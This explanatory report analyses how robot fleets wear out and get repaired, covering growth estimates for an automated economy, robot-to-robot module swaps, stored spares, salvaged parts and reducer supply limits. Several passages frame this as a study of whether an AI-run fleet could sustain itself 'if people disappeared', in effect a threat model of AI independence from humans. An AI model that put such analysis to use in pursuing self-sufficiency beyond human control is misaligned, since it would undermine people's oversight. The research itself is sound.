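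In a young fleet, some of the burden of wear comes later. Suppose a fleet doubles from 50 million to 100 million robots in a year and then stops growing. If every robot lasts exactly five years, the 50 million built that year will all wear out in the same year. The factories could replace them in time if they had kept their full capacity, but not if they had closed half their lines because a steady fleet needs only 20 million replacements a year on average.

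Upkeep also slows growth, because a robot that is repairing another robot isn't building anything. If the humanoids spend 30 percent of their hours on upkeep, and gross growth falls in proportion, it drops from 0.69 to 0.49 a year. With a five-year life and constant replacement, the doubling time becomes 2.4 years. With a two-year life, the fleet shrinks slightly, although it would grow if upkeep took no time.

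### How estimates of an industrial explosion treat wear

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, from May 2025, estimates that a robot economy could initially double in about a year. If that figure doesn't account for replacing worn-out robots, a five-year robot life stretches the doubling time to between 1.04 and 1.4 years. If it does, and a constant share of the fleet is replaced each year, the fleet must build about 0.89 new robots a year for each existing one, instead of 0.69.

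A more detailed estimate explicitly subtracts wear. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, starts from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It adds the machines and buildings each industry needs, replaces human workers with robots and computing, and calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested all its output. Each industry must replace what has worn out before anything counts as growth. The rates of wear come from official statistics and are 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures.

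In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series' author Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that an automated economy would double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He contrasts this with today's economy, which consumes about four-fifths of its output and invests the rest, mostly to replace worn-out capital. Automation would speed up growth mainly by making it worthwhile to build more factories than there are people to staff them.

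Under the official rates, a machine loses the same fraction of its value each year whether it runs for one shift or three. That suits pipelines and buildings, which deteriorate even when idle, but not gears and bearings, which wear with use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests what happens if wear rises in proportion to output. With factories staffed around the clock, the growth rate falls by about 2.5 percentage points, from 85 to 82.5 percent a year. At the theoretical maximum, where no machine ever stops, it falls by 9 points, from 138 to 129 percent. The doubling time lengthens by only nine days in the first case, from a base of ten months, and by 13 days in the second, from a base of six months.

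The effect could be larger for robots than for industrial capital as a whole, which includes many buildings. At a depreciation rate of 10 to 20 percent a year, equipment lasts 5 to 10 years on average. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 10,000 to 20,000 hours, which a robot working nonstop would reach in 1.1 to 2.3 years. However, the official rates may overstate wear, because a large share of official depreciation reflects obsolescence, and the model assumes no new technology that could make machines obsolete.

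The input-output tables date from 2017 and can't show how long a humanoid lasts. The formula for the cost of labor in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a separate depreciation rate for robots. If robots depreciate like other equipment in the tables, that rate implies a life of 5 to 10 years. A typical factory arm used 5,000 hours a year lasts for the equivalent of about six to nine years of continuous work, which gives this range some support. The only figures for humanoids are plans, such as Agility's assumption that the next Digit will last five years.

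### How short a robot life could the growth estimate withstand?

In the simple calculation, a fleet whose robots last only a year shrinks. Short robot lifetimes matter much less in the input-output model, because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output at maximum growth. The model assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Factories, machines and power plants take much longer to reproduce, so they determine how fast the economy can grow. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise concludes that making robots is a minor constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials.

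One of the model's own tests gives a rough idea of how short a robot's life could be. With factories staffed around the clock, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds growth of 0.79 a year. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing labor takes ten times as much computing, growth falls to 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years. A shorter robot life also raises costs, so it is possible to work out how short a life would cost as much as the tenfold price:

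1. A growing economy has to add robots and replace old ones, so each year it spends a fraction of its robots' price equal to its growth rate plus their replacement rate.
2. With growth of 0.46 and a replacement rate of 0.15, in the middle of the range for equipment, it spends 0.61 of the price each year.
3. At ten times the normal price, this is 6.1 normal prices a year.
4. Robots at the normal price cost the same if their replacement rate is 6.1 − 0.46, or about 5.6 a year. They then last about two months.

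By this estimate, the economy could still double in about a year and a half if robots lasted only two months. But the model also assumes that each robot works at a human's pace for nearly every hour of the year. If robots worked at a third of that pace and spent 30 percent of their hours on upkeep, the economy would need more than four times as many. Each would then have to last about a year to stay within the same budget.

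A factory arm could probably last a year, and perhaps so could a humanoid that gets regular repairs. But the calculation leaves out delivery times and assumes that factories can expand robot production as easily as the tables imply. A shortage of a single component, such as precision bearings, could delay replacements even if robots made up a tiny share of the economy's output.

### Would a growing fleet want durable robots?

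Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that a fast-growing economy should often build cheap machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it will grow more than a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. By the time the machine is old, it will be a negligible part of the total, so the materials that made it durable would have been more useful in other machines at the start.

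A fleet might choose between a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts ten years and one that costs $70,000 and lasts three. The yearly cost of each is its price times the sum of its replacement rate and the return the money could earn elsewhere. In an ordinary economy with a return of 5 percent, the durable robot costs $15,000 a year and the cheap one about $27,000. In an economy that doubles every year, the return is 69 percent, so the durable robot costs about $79,000 a year and the cheap one about $72,000.

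It is uncertain how far designers could take this. The series describes a 10 percent cut in the capital each industry needs as probably conservative. Its more ambitious limits for each type of machine are estimates by the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them. It also notes that some parts can't shrink much, because a foundation has to carry its load and a cable has to carry its current. The same applies to a robot's gears. By the bearing formula, a ball bearing with 20 percent less rated capacity would last about half as long under the same load, so a small saving in price could bring many more repairs.

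If the cheap robot also breaks down more often, its extra upkeep could cancel the saving. The $7,000 difference in the example is about 9 percent of the durable robot's yearly cost, so the cheap robot loses its advantage if upkeep takes about 9 percentage points more of its time. A humanoid that fails weekly and takes 50 hours to repair would lose that much time if its mean time between failures were a quarter shorter.

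An AI population that wanted only to survive, not to grow, would have more reason to make its robots last. It would gain nothing from putting the materials saved by making robots less durable into more factories, and every robot that wore out would use up spare parts or factory capacity. A fleet of 1,000 robots needs 100 replacements a year if they last ten years and 333 if they last three. Robots designed for rapid growth could therefore serve a fleet poorly if it later lost part of its supply chain.

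## Who repairs robot fleets now, and which repairs can robots do?

People still maintain the large robot fleets in warehouses and on sidewalks, and the owners rarely publish how much labor this takes. Robots can charge themselves and do much of their own calibration, and in a few demonstrations they have swapped modules on other robots. The best-documented swap outside a laboratory took place on the International Space Station, where people on the ground controlled the robot. Nobody appears to have convincingly shown a robot opening another robot's joint, replacing a worn bearing or gear, and getting the joint working again.

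### The people behind warehouse and delivery robots

Amazon has about a million robots, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*. They include drive units that carry shelves of goods around its warehouses. Amazon lists several kinds of staff who look after the robots: flow control specialists who manage the day's work, floor monitors who oversee contact between people and mobile robots, and reliability maintenance engineers who keep the equipment running.

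The published figures don't include the number of people needed per robot. eWeek reports a 30 percent rise in maintenance and engineering roles at a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, but gives no headcount. Jackie Underberg, a director of engineering research at Amazon, expects the company to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians as it has now. The work per robot could still fall if the fleet grows faster than the number of technicians. BTW Media points out that Amazon's filings don't report robot maintenance or recovery labor separately, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of workers to robots.

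People also do the jobs that robots can't finish. BTW Media describes a trial of Vulcan Pick, an Amazon robot that takes items out of storage, in which 90.9 percent of attempts succeeded. But the robot put off some requests and failed at others, so it completed only 4,690 of 6,561 requests, or about 71.5 percent. The same gap could appear in repair work if a robot succeeds at nine in ten of the repairs it attempts but skips the hard ones, and so completes a much smaller share of the repairs needed.

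Delivery robots sometimes need a person to set them upright. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 food deliveries with each of seven navigation systems, all steering the same commercial robot. Depending on the system, the robot tipped over or hit something so hard that a person would have had to rescue it in 9 to 36 percent of runs. The system with the fewest rescues barely moved, and the one with the most on-time deliveries needed rescue in 20 percent of its runs, or about once every nine minutes of driving.

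None of the simulated systems would have made money, so real fleets presumably do better. The model starts from a yearly repair cost, set as a fraction of the robot's price, and scales it with the number of rescues. It therefore assumes that twice as many accidents mean twice the repair bill. Kim and colleagues observe that delivery and robotics companies disclose few operating figures and keep their cost breakdowns private.

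Much of the human work is day-to-day upkeep rather than repair of broken parts. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) uses the word "care" for the work people do around robots that handle laboratory experiments: refilling the liquid that cells grow in, checking that everything is in the right place, teaching the robot new positions and sorting out errors. The paper presents a design concept for a laboratory that would do all this itself, so that a scientist would only have to give instructions such as when to change the liquid. A robot fleet without people would need the same kind of care from its first day.

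### Charging, batteries and calibration

Robots routinely charge themselves. Robot vacuum cleaners have driven back to their docks for about twenty years, and many warehouse robots do the same. Changing a battery is harder because the robot has to handle a heavy pack and line up its contacts. In July 2025, UBTech released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid taking a spent battery out of its own back and fitting a charged one from a rack. The video suggests that humanoids can do this job, but it doesn't show how often the swap fails.

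Calibration needs little physical skill, since a camera and a patterned board are enough to correct most joint errors. Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues (2025), in *Maintenance automation*, tested a robot arm that calibrated its sensors during each maintenance job. Calibration and gripping together took 20 to 37 seconds. Recalibrating a joint after a repair takes more work, but the process is well understood.

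There is less evidence that robots can handle lubrication. The same arm succeeded in all five trials of removing and refitting a screwed cover, as it would to change a machine's cooling lubricant. Nobody seems to have published a test of one robot changing another's gear oil. That job also involves removing a plug, draining and refilling, so it probably requires no fundamentally new skill.

### Robots that swap modules on other robots

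Around 2000, Curt Bererton and Pradeep Khosla of Carnegie Mellon University built two small robots that could repair each other. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes them as the first of their kind. One robot used a forklift mechanism to lift electrical modules out of the other and put new ones in. In *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2001), a person controlled the repairing robot remotely, and the swaps took place on a test bed. *Toward a Team of Robots with Repair Capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2000) describes a camera system that let a robot dock with its teammate by itself.

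The robots showed that the idea could work with the technology of the time, but they couldn't replace the parts that made them move. Bererton expected progress in smaller steps. Robots would first identify their own faulty parts for a human technician, as some factory arms now do. They would then learn to tow one another to a technician or an automated workshop.

A later robot from Johns Hopkins University, the Hex-DMR II, has replaceable wheels as well. Davis, Sevimli and colleagues (2016), in *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair*, describe a six-sided hub with room for twelve modules. A robot needs seven of them to work and to repair others: three drive modules and one each for power, control, camera and manipulator. The other five slots can hold spares. A repair goes like this:

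1. The repairing robot finds its teammate by colored markers on top of the hub.
2. It circles the teammate and reads the barcode on each module until it reaches the faulty one.
3. It pushes a pin into the module, unscrews it from the hub and backs away.
4. It puts the old module down and fetches a new one.
5. It finds the empty slot, pushes the new module in and turns the screw until the motor stalls.

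Davis and colleagues tested removal and insertion by remote control, then had the robot do both autonomously with a battery module. The robot removed the module repeatedly and could also insert it, but not reliably, and they give no success rate. Insertion is harder because the robot has to line up a module it is carrying, and small errors matter more. The robot also did not have to work out which module was faulty.

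The design simplified the job. Tapered pins guide each module into place and should tolerate errors of up to 2.5 millimetres. Every module comes off the same way, and the team cut the electrical signals through each connector from 20 to four. Even so, the last few millimetres of travel caused problems.

Other researchers avoid the problem by building robots from many similar units. Process Online's *Research*, an article on mobile robots that can merge, describes a system of ten units that can remove or replace a faulty unit, including the one acting as the "brain". *Robot Metabolism* (2024) goes further with modules called Truss Links, which build larger robots by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The only outside help they can receive is from robots made of the same parts. These robots can discard a broken unit and keep working, but they still need a supply of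 working units and are far from doing a humanoid's work.

### A camera swap on the space station

Dextre, a Canadian repair robot in regular service on the International Space Station, works at the end of the station's large arm, Canadarm2. It first replaced failed equipment in 2011, when it swapped a faulty circuit-breaker box, according to the Canadian Space Agency (2011). Astronauts had previously done this job on spacewalks. But the box belonged to the station, so the robot system was not repairing itself.

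The Canadian Space Agency (2014) announced the May 2014 work on Canadarm2 in advance as the first robotic self-repair in space. A camera near the arm's elbow had been sending back hazy images. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Robotic Arm Is About To Repair Itself in Space* describes the plan for Dextre to fetch a new camera from the space station's Japanese module and move the old one to a less critical position. Dextre, Canadarm2 and their mobile base form a single servicing system, so the system would be replacing one of its own parts.

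The agency confirmed the new camera's installation in posts on 27 May, including one saying that Dextre had released the camera and was backing away. Universe Today's *Space robot fixes itself, takes selfie as funny livetweet happens* (2014) quotes these posts and reports that people on the ground controlled the work, which took several days. Dextre lifted the equipment by handles made for its grippers, so engineers had prepared for such repairs long before the camera failed.

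| Demonstration | Part replaced | Human help | Reported success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bererton and Khosla, 2001 | Modules of a similar robot | Remote operator | Worked; no rate given | Test bed |
| Hex-DMR II, 2016 | Another robot's battery module | None during the autonomous tests | Removal repeatable, insertion unreliable | Laboratory |
| Dextre, 2014 | Camera on Canadarm2 | Ground controllers | New camera installed | In service |
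| Walker S2, 2025 | Its own battery | None shown | No rate given | Company video |

Only one of these robots has a record of real repairs, and people controlled it while it made them. The swap is still relevant to a fleet run by AI, because an AI could in principle take over the controllers' work. But the AI would have to work without their experience, and in places where nobody had fitted special handles.

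### Teams designed to maintain themselves

Robots that maintain one another would be useful at nuclear waste sites, where a contaminated robot is hard to bring out for service. *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (Shi and Veres, 2021), from the University of Sheffield, develops a theory of such teams. It defines a team as self-maintaining at robustness level k if the robots can identify and replace all failed modules when up to k fail at once. A team at level two might not recover from three simultaneous failures.

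Shi and Veres divide a robot into core modules for movement, power, computing, communication, manipulation and, where needed, protection against hazards such as radiation. The manipulator matters most, since a team with no working arm can't replace anything. Connectors must work even if the module on one side has failed. Those between core modules must also be strong enough for one robot to pull another out of soft ground.

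Each module regularly signals that it is still working. If a whole robot stops signaling, the other robots treat it as needing repair. This method detects dead modules more easily than worn ones, because a gearbox can lose accuracy for months while its electronics keep sending the normal signal.

Broken robots get their replacements from a shared store. Unused spares don't wear through use, so a simple formula gives the chance that one type of module keeps working for a time t, if failures are random and every swap succeeds:

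chance = e^(−t/M) × (1 + t/M + (t/M)²/2 + …)

M is the module's mean time between failures (MTBF). The first term in the brackets covers the original module, and each spare adds another term. The table gives the chance of getting through 1,000 hours.

| Module | Spares | Chance of lasting 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF of 1,000 hours | 0 | 37% |
| MTBF of 1,000 hours | 1 | 74% |
| MTBF of 1,000 hours | 2 | 92% |
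| MTBF of 10,000 hours | 0 | 90% |

Two spares are therefore slightly better than a module that is ten times as reliable. *Planning to Fail* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) found something similar for a whole mission. A repairable team was more likely to finish than a team that couldn't make repairs but had components ten times as reliable.

The advantage disappears if swaps often go wrong. If a failed swap leaves the robot permanently broken, a cheap module with two spares would need about 98 percent of swaps to succeed to match the reliable one. With unlimited spares, 90 percent would be enough. Davis and colleagues found insertion unreliable but didn't measure how often it failed, so it isn't clear that their robot would have reached either rate.

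Repair also has drawbacks that a simple model can miss. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, modelled how much more work a team could do if its robots repaired one another, and found cases where this ability probably wouldn't be worthwhile. One likely case is a short mission in which few robots fail. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu (2005), in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, object that this model leaves out the time repairs take and the effect of repair equipment on reliability. Including them would make repair look less worthwhile.

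Shi and Veres also use a computer to choose the quality and number of modules in an example with six robots. The best designs still have a reliability above 0.9 after 120 months, but this result depends heavily on the failure rates they assume. Their least reliable module has a failure rate of 0.0079 a month, or a mean time between failures of over ten years (about 92,000 hours). The field robots that Carlson and Murphy studied averaged 6 to 24 hours between failures. Shi and Veres also expect people to restock the store regularly when robots work in an isolated area.

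### What modules cost

Dividing a robot into modules makes repairs easier, but it adds weight and connectors. The humanoid with 30 actuators, each with an MTBF of 30,000 hours, has an overall MTBF of 1,000 hours. Adding a connector with an MTBF of 300,000 hours to each actuator raises the robot's failure rate by a tenth and lowers its MTBF to about 909 hours. If the extra weight raises the load on its ball bearings by 10 percent, their life falls by a quarter.

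Faster repairs can easily make up for this. If replacing a part inside the original robot takes 50 hours and swapping a module takes two, availability rises from about 95 percent to 99.8 percent. Shi and Veres point out that modules also make the whole system simpler than a component-based design, which requires robots to locate faults more precisely.

They also note that replacing small components can be cheaper and less wasteful than replacing whole modules. In their model, the average cost of upkeep is the failure rate times the cost of each replacement. If a $3,000 forearm module contains a $150 wrist motor that fails every 1,000 hours, replacing the forearm each time costs $3 an hour in parts, while replacing only the motor costs 15 cents an hour. A fleet of 1,000 humanoids that each worked 7,000 hours a year and failed every 909 hours would need about 7,700 modules replaced a year,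 many with only one bad part.

Designers can choose how large to make each replaceable module. If a whole arm is one module, it needs only one connector and is easy to diagnose, but a single failed finger motor takes the entire arm out of use. Separate modules for the hand, forearm and upper arm reduce waste but add connectors to each robot. If every bearing were separately replaceable, the robot would be heavy, loose and hard to seal.

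A fleet could get most of the benefits of both by swapping large modules in the field and repairing the damaged ones later in a workshop. A robot with a damaged forearm would return to work within hours, and the forearm could wait until a bench was free. A workshop would also give robots better conditions for delicate work, with bright light, clamps, clean surfaces and fixed arms that don't have to balance.

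*Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021) adds a method for assigning repair jobs to members of a team. This would help with queues, since another robot may have a more suitable arm than the nearest free one. But the method doesn't cover how to carry out the repair.

### Working out how to take a machine apart

A robot can repeat one program if every module comes off in the same way. For general repair, it must be able to work out the steps for a machine it hasn't taken apart before. *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025; first published in a journal in 2017) describes a planner for this problem that uses the machine's computer-aided design (CAD) model, a digital drawing that includes each part's shape and position.

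The planner works in roughly these steps:

1. It lists which surfaces touch and which parts are screwed together.
2. For each part, it starts with every direction in which a loose object could move and removes those that the neighboring parts block. A block on a table can move in half of all directions, because the table blocks the other half.
3. It uses the remaining directions to decide whether the part is fixed, can slide or turn, or is free.
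4. It chooses a basic action (move, twist, pull or put) and a tool, and repeats this until the broken part is free.
5. It orders the actions according to which parts the robot can see and reach, and plans a path that avoids collisions.

The software checks the drawing against depth-camera measurements of the real machine and combines the two, allowing for errors in each. The planner is fast because it only compares lists of directions. In two simple examples, finding the possible movements took about 0.06 seconds per part on an ordinary laptop processor.

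In later work from 2022, Friedrich and colleagues connected this planner to a real arm with a camera and a force sensor. The robot first moves roughly into place, then corrects its position by camera, and uses the force sensor when parts touch. To reassemble the machine, it follows the steps in reverse. The team tried four jobs five times each and counted a trial as successful only if nobody helped.

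| Job | Average time | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 4.5 minutes | 4 of 5 |
| Panel with two screws | 7.8 minutes | 4 of 5 |
| Cover for cooling lubricant | 8.4 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| Replacing a valve | 9.1 minutes | 4 of 5 |

For the valve, the robot arm had to remove two screws and an air hose, take the valve out, then reassemble everything. Altogether, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. With so few trials, its true success rate on jobs like these could be from about 62 to 97 percent.

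In one of the three failures, a noisy force reading made the robot act as if the peg had started to enter the hole before it had. In the other two, the screwdriver failed to pick up a screw from its holder. None of the three came from a bad plan, and a better tool might have prevented the two screwdriver failures. Today's robots may well do better overall. The earlier Xiaomi example suggests that a humanoid's success rate on a simple assembly job can improve a lot within months.

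### Why bench repair is still missing

Replacing a valve is close to a module swap, because the robot removes the whole unit and doesn't repair anything inside it. Friedrich and colleagues describe their work as assembly and disassembly rather than repair. To rebuild a robot's joint, the arm would have to open the actuator, take out the worn bearing or gear without damaging the parts around it, and fit a new part well enough for the joint to run for thousands of hours. No robot has convincingly demonstrated this, so bench repair is the lowest level of upkeep for which robots still lack an essential skill.

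Part of the difficulty is mechanical. The arm's camera-guided positioning was off by an average of 1.2 millimetres, while Harmonic Drive's strain-wave gears need alignment to within 0.01 to 0.07 millimetres. Shaped surfaces and bolts can guide a part the rest of the way, but only if the robot can sense when it is pushing in the wrong direction. The arm's force controller updated 50 times a second and sometimes responded too slowly to keep the tool in contact.

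The robot also had only one arm, and its planner could remove only one part at a time. Some joints are easier to take apart if several parts are removed together and then separated on the bench. Reassembling a strain-wave gear may take two hands, one to hold the flexible cup and the other to slide in the hub. Friedrich and colleagues name two-armed work as a next step, and many humanoids already have two arms.

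Worn parts are a harder problem. A plan based on a CAD model assumes that a screw will turn and a bearing will slide off its shaft, but after years of use the screw may have rusted in place and the bearing may be stuck. Friedrich and colleagues leave open what the robot should do when wear or corrosion stops a part from coming off. A human mechanic might try heat, oil, a different tool or a sharper pull, and would stop if they felt the thread begin to strip.

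Experience from factories and recycling plants applies only partly to repair. Assembly-line robots usually handle clean, new parts in known positions. Recycling robots have to handle products that differ from their drawings, so researchers often combine cameras with CAD models. But a recycler can break a housing to reach the metal inside, while a repair robot has to leave the housing usable and decide which other parts are good enough to keep.

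The missing skill is therefore handling used parts whose condition the robot can't know in advance. The robot must sense how a part responds to force, change its method when the first one fails, and judge whether a slightly worn surface will last. AI models might learn this by practising on many broken actuators, though rust and damaged threads are hard to simulate well. A good test would have a robot rebuild dozens of worn actuators from working robots, each with different faults, without remote help. The rebuilt units would then run alongside ones that technicians had repaired.

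## Where would replacement actuators, bearings and batteries come from?

If people disappeared, a robot fleet could use stored spares, take parts from other machines, or make new ones. A small fleet could probably run on old parts for years, though its batteries and grease might fail before its gears. A fleet of millions would soon need working factories. Precision reducers would then be the scarcest parts, but even plentiful parts such as bearings come from factories that people run.

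### Spares in storage

Spare parts age even in storage. According to NSK's *Bearing Storage*, the company guarantees its bearings for one year in storage, and up to five years should be possible in closed packaging with steady temperatures and dry air. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Storage conditions for extended storage* gives a limit of four years for industrial gear units in a temperate climate. Someone has to seal each unit in plastic with a drying agent and regularly check the humidity inside.

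Stored reducers also need to be run regularly. Sumitomo (2021) tells owners who plan to store a unit for more than a year to run it without a load for a few minutes every two or three months. After two years, it tells them to replace the seals and grease before using the unit. If each run took a robot 15 minutes, including unpacking, and each reducer needed five runs a year, a store of 10,000 reducers would take 12,500 hours of work a year, enough to occupy nearly two robots full-time.

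Manufacturers' storage limits for spare parts are probably cautious, since a manufacturer has little to gain from promising that an old part will work. Steel parts may stay usable for much longer than their limits if they don't rust. Rubber ages chemically, but designers can choose long-lived types. *Parker EPS Seal Shelf Life* (Seaborn, 2018) lists the seal maker Parker's limits: three years for one common synthetic rubber, 15 years for nitrile, and no limit for silicone or fluorocarbon rubber. Mobil's *Shelf life recommendations* gives oils and greases a typical life of five years in sealed containers, after which a laboratory should test them. A fleet that could do these tests could keep using old grease for as long as the grease passed.

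Batteries lose capacity in storage because of slow chemical reactions inside the cells. Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of insights*, tracked 232 lithium-ion cells of eight commercial types for up to 13 years. One type, stored half charged at 24°C, fell to 90 percent of its original capacity after 231 weeks (about 4.4 years). A robot could still use such a cell but would have to recharge a little more often.

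Cold storage slows this loss. In *Analysis of Lithium-ion Battery Cells Degradation Based on Different Manufacturers* (2020), one type of lithium iron phosphate cell lost 5.33 percent of its capacity in 30 months at 35°C, but only 0.33 percent at 10°C. Storing cells at a low charge also helps. In simulations from *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), a fully charged cell at 10°C lost more capacity in a year than a cell at 30 percent charge did at 40°C.

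If the loss at 10°C continued at the same pace, the iron phosphate cells would take about 75 years to lose 10 percent, but such projections are unreliable. Lam and colleagues used results from 45 and 60°C to predict a storage life of 128 weeks at 24°C for a cell type that actually lasted 231. Cells of the same type also aged at different rates in the same conditions, so a fleet would have to test its stored batteries instead of relying on an expiry date.

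Suppose a fleet of 1,000 humanoids needs ten years of spares. If a set of reducers lasts five years on average, the fleet needs 2,000 sets. If each robot wears out a battery pack in 250 days, as in the earlier example of four full charges a day, the fleet needs 14,600 packs. The last packs would be in storage for almost ten years before use.

### Parts from other machines

The best source of a spare actuator is a broken robot of the same model. If the humanoid with 30 actuators, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 30,000 hours, works 7,000 hours a year, half of a fleet would stop within about five weeks without repairs. If the robots used every good actuator from broken robots to repair others, half the fleet would still be working after three years. This assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that every swap succeeds, and that the actuators in all types of joint fail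 equally often.

A small working fleet with many donor robots would last far longer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If all were the same model, with 30 actuators each, they would contain 480,000 actuators. One hundred working robots would need 700 replacement actuators a year, so the supply would last almost 700 years if nothing aged in storage. For a fleet this small, the age of the grease, batteries and electronics would matter much more than the number of gears.

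Humanoids come from many makers, and their joints differ in shape, voltage and software. Other machines are even harder to use for parts. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production of robot arms at about 570,000. If each has six reducers, that year's arms contain about 3.4 million reducers, but many are too big for a humanoid's joint or have the wrong bolt holes. A workshop could make adapter plates, and AI could write new control software, though adapters add weight and can work loose. If people disappeared, many car factories would no longer need their robot arms, and it might be easier to use these whole at repair benches than to take them apart.

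A used part also has an unknown history, and a camera can't see cracks below a bearing's surface. But hours of use alone may add little risk. By Harmonic Drive's figures, a new strain-wave gear has a 90 percent chance of lasting 7,000 hours at rated load and speed, which is its L10 life, and the average life is five times that. If half the gears reach that average and their lives follow a Weibull distribution, the shape parameter is only about 1.17, so the failure rate rises slowly with age. On these assumptions, a gear that has already lasted 14,000 hours has an 87 percent chance of lasting another 7,000.

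A gear that has been through a crash may be in poor condition even if it has few running hours. Before fitting a salvaged reducer, a robot could run it on a bench and measure its vibration, torque and backlash. For batteries, it would need to test both capacity and resistance, because Lam and colleagues found that the two don't reliably change together. A cell may hold plenty of energy but deliver it too slowly for heavy lifting.

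Electric cars would be a large source of battery cells. One 60-kilowatt-hour car battery contains enough cells for 30 robot packs of 2 kilowatt-hours each. But the robots would have to open the battery, sort the cells and weld them into new packs. As with gears, they would need bench repair skills to make full use of the cells.

### Which parts limit new production?

Denain and Rivière listed the components of a low- to mid-range humanoid to find out which would run out first. For each component, they divided their estimate of annual world production by the number in one robot. Their humanoid has six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, and four cycloidal reducers, a group that includes the RV reducers in factory robot arms. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A year's production of either type would be enough for about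 500,000 humanoids, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025.

| Component | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal and RV reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2,500,000 |
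| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The screws in the table turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, which some designs use to move the legs. Denain and Rivière think their production estimates for screws, torque sensors, encoders and motors are probably too low, because public data are scarce. They don't consider bearings or batteries a constraint. Each year the world makes tens of billions of bearings and about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries.

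These ceilings assume that robots get the entire world supply of each component, but other buyers need them too. If half of the arms built in 2025 used three cycloidal reducers each, they took 855,000, which would leave enough for about 286,000 humanoids. The factories would also have to make the right sizes, since a reducer for a heavy factory arm won't fit in a humanoid's elbow.

Better hands would also reduce the number of humanoids that current reducer output could supply. The study's humanoid has simple hands, and Denain and Rivière warn that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers per robot. Their figures imply that each humanoid has 22 reducers, 12 of which are strain-wave gears. If the total rose to 66 and all the extra ones were strain-wave gears, each robot would need 56 of them, and the current output of 12 million a year would supply only about 214,000 humanoids.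 Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories might struggle to make them. A fleet could use fewer reducers by giving dexterous hands only to the robots that do delicate repairs.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in them. A new robot factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, but it usually takes two years or more in the West.

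All these forecasts assume that human engineers, managers and workers carry out the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave aside robots that build robots, which could speed up the expansion later. Their figures therefore describe the supply people could create. A fleet without people would have to take over the factories people had built or build its own.

### How large a fleet could the reducer supply sustain?

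A production ceiling also limits how many robots a fleet can maintain. If every new reducer goes into an existing robot, the limit is:

sustainable fleet = sets of reducers made per year × average reducer life in years

A supply of 500,000 reducer sets a year could maintain a fleet of 1 million humanoids if reducers last two years, or 2.5 million if they last five. The table applies the same calculation to the 2030 forecasts.

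| Reducer supply | Sets a year | Fleet at a two-year life | Fleet at a five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ceiling | 500,000 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| 2030, expected growth | 1.5–3 million | 3–6 million | 7.5–15 million |
| 2030, sudden surge in demand | 5–15 million | 10–30 million | 25–75 million |

Based on Harmonic Drive's average life figure, a gear that runs 7,000 hours a year at its rated load and speed would last about five years. Falls and heavy lifting could shorten that considerably. The fleet sizes are also upper limits, because they leave no reducers for new robots. If a third of the supply went into new robots, the sustainable fleet would be a third smaller.

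Current reducer output would hardly limit smaller fleets. If reducers last five years, 100,000 humanoids would need 20,000 replacement sets a year, or 4 percent of that output. If robots learned bench repair, they would need fewer new strain-wave gears, because they could replace only the worn bearing.

### Plentiful parts still need factories

Plentiful parts would be no easier to replace if their factories stopped. If each humanoid had 100 bearings and needed all of them replaced every year, a million humanoids would use 100 million bearings a year, less than 1 percent of world output. But if nobody ran the bearing factories, output would fall to zero, just as it would for reducers. The main difference is that people would leave behind far more bearings than reducers, in warehouses and in other machines.

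Making new bearings requires clean, hard steel, furnaces to treat it, grinding machines to shape it, and instruments to check the result. The grinding machines also have bearings, and they use up abrasive wheels and coolant. Battery factories need lithium compounds, graphite and very dry air, while motors need copper and usually rare-earth magnets. Encoders and controllers need chips, which have a much longer supply chain. A fleet could simplify the work by using a few standard sizes instead of the thousands that people use, but it would still need every step.

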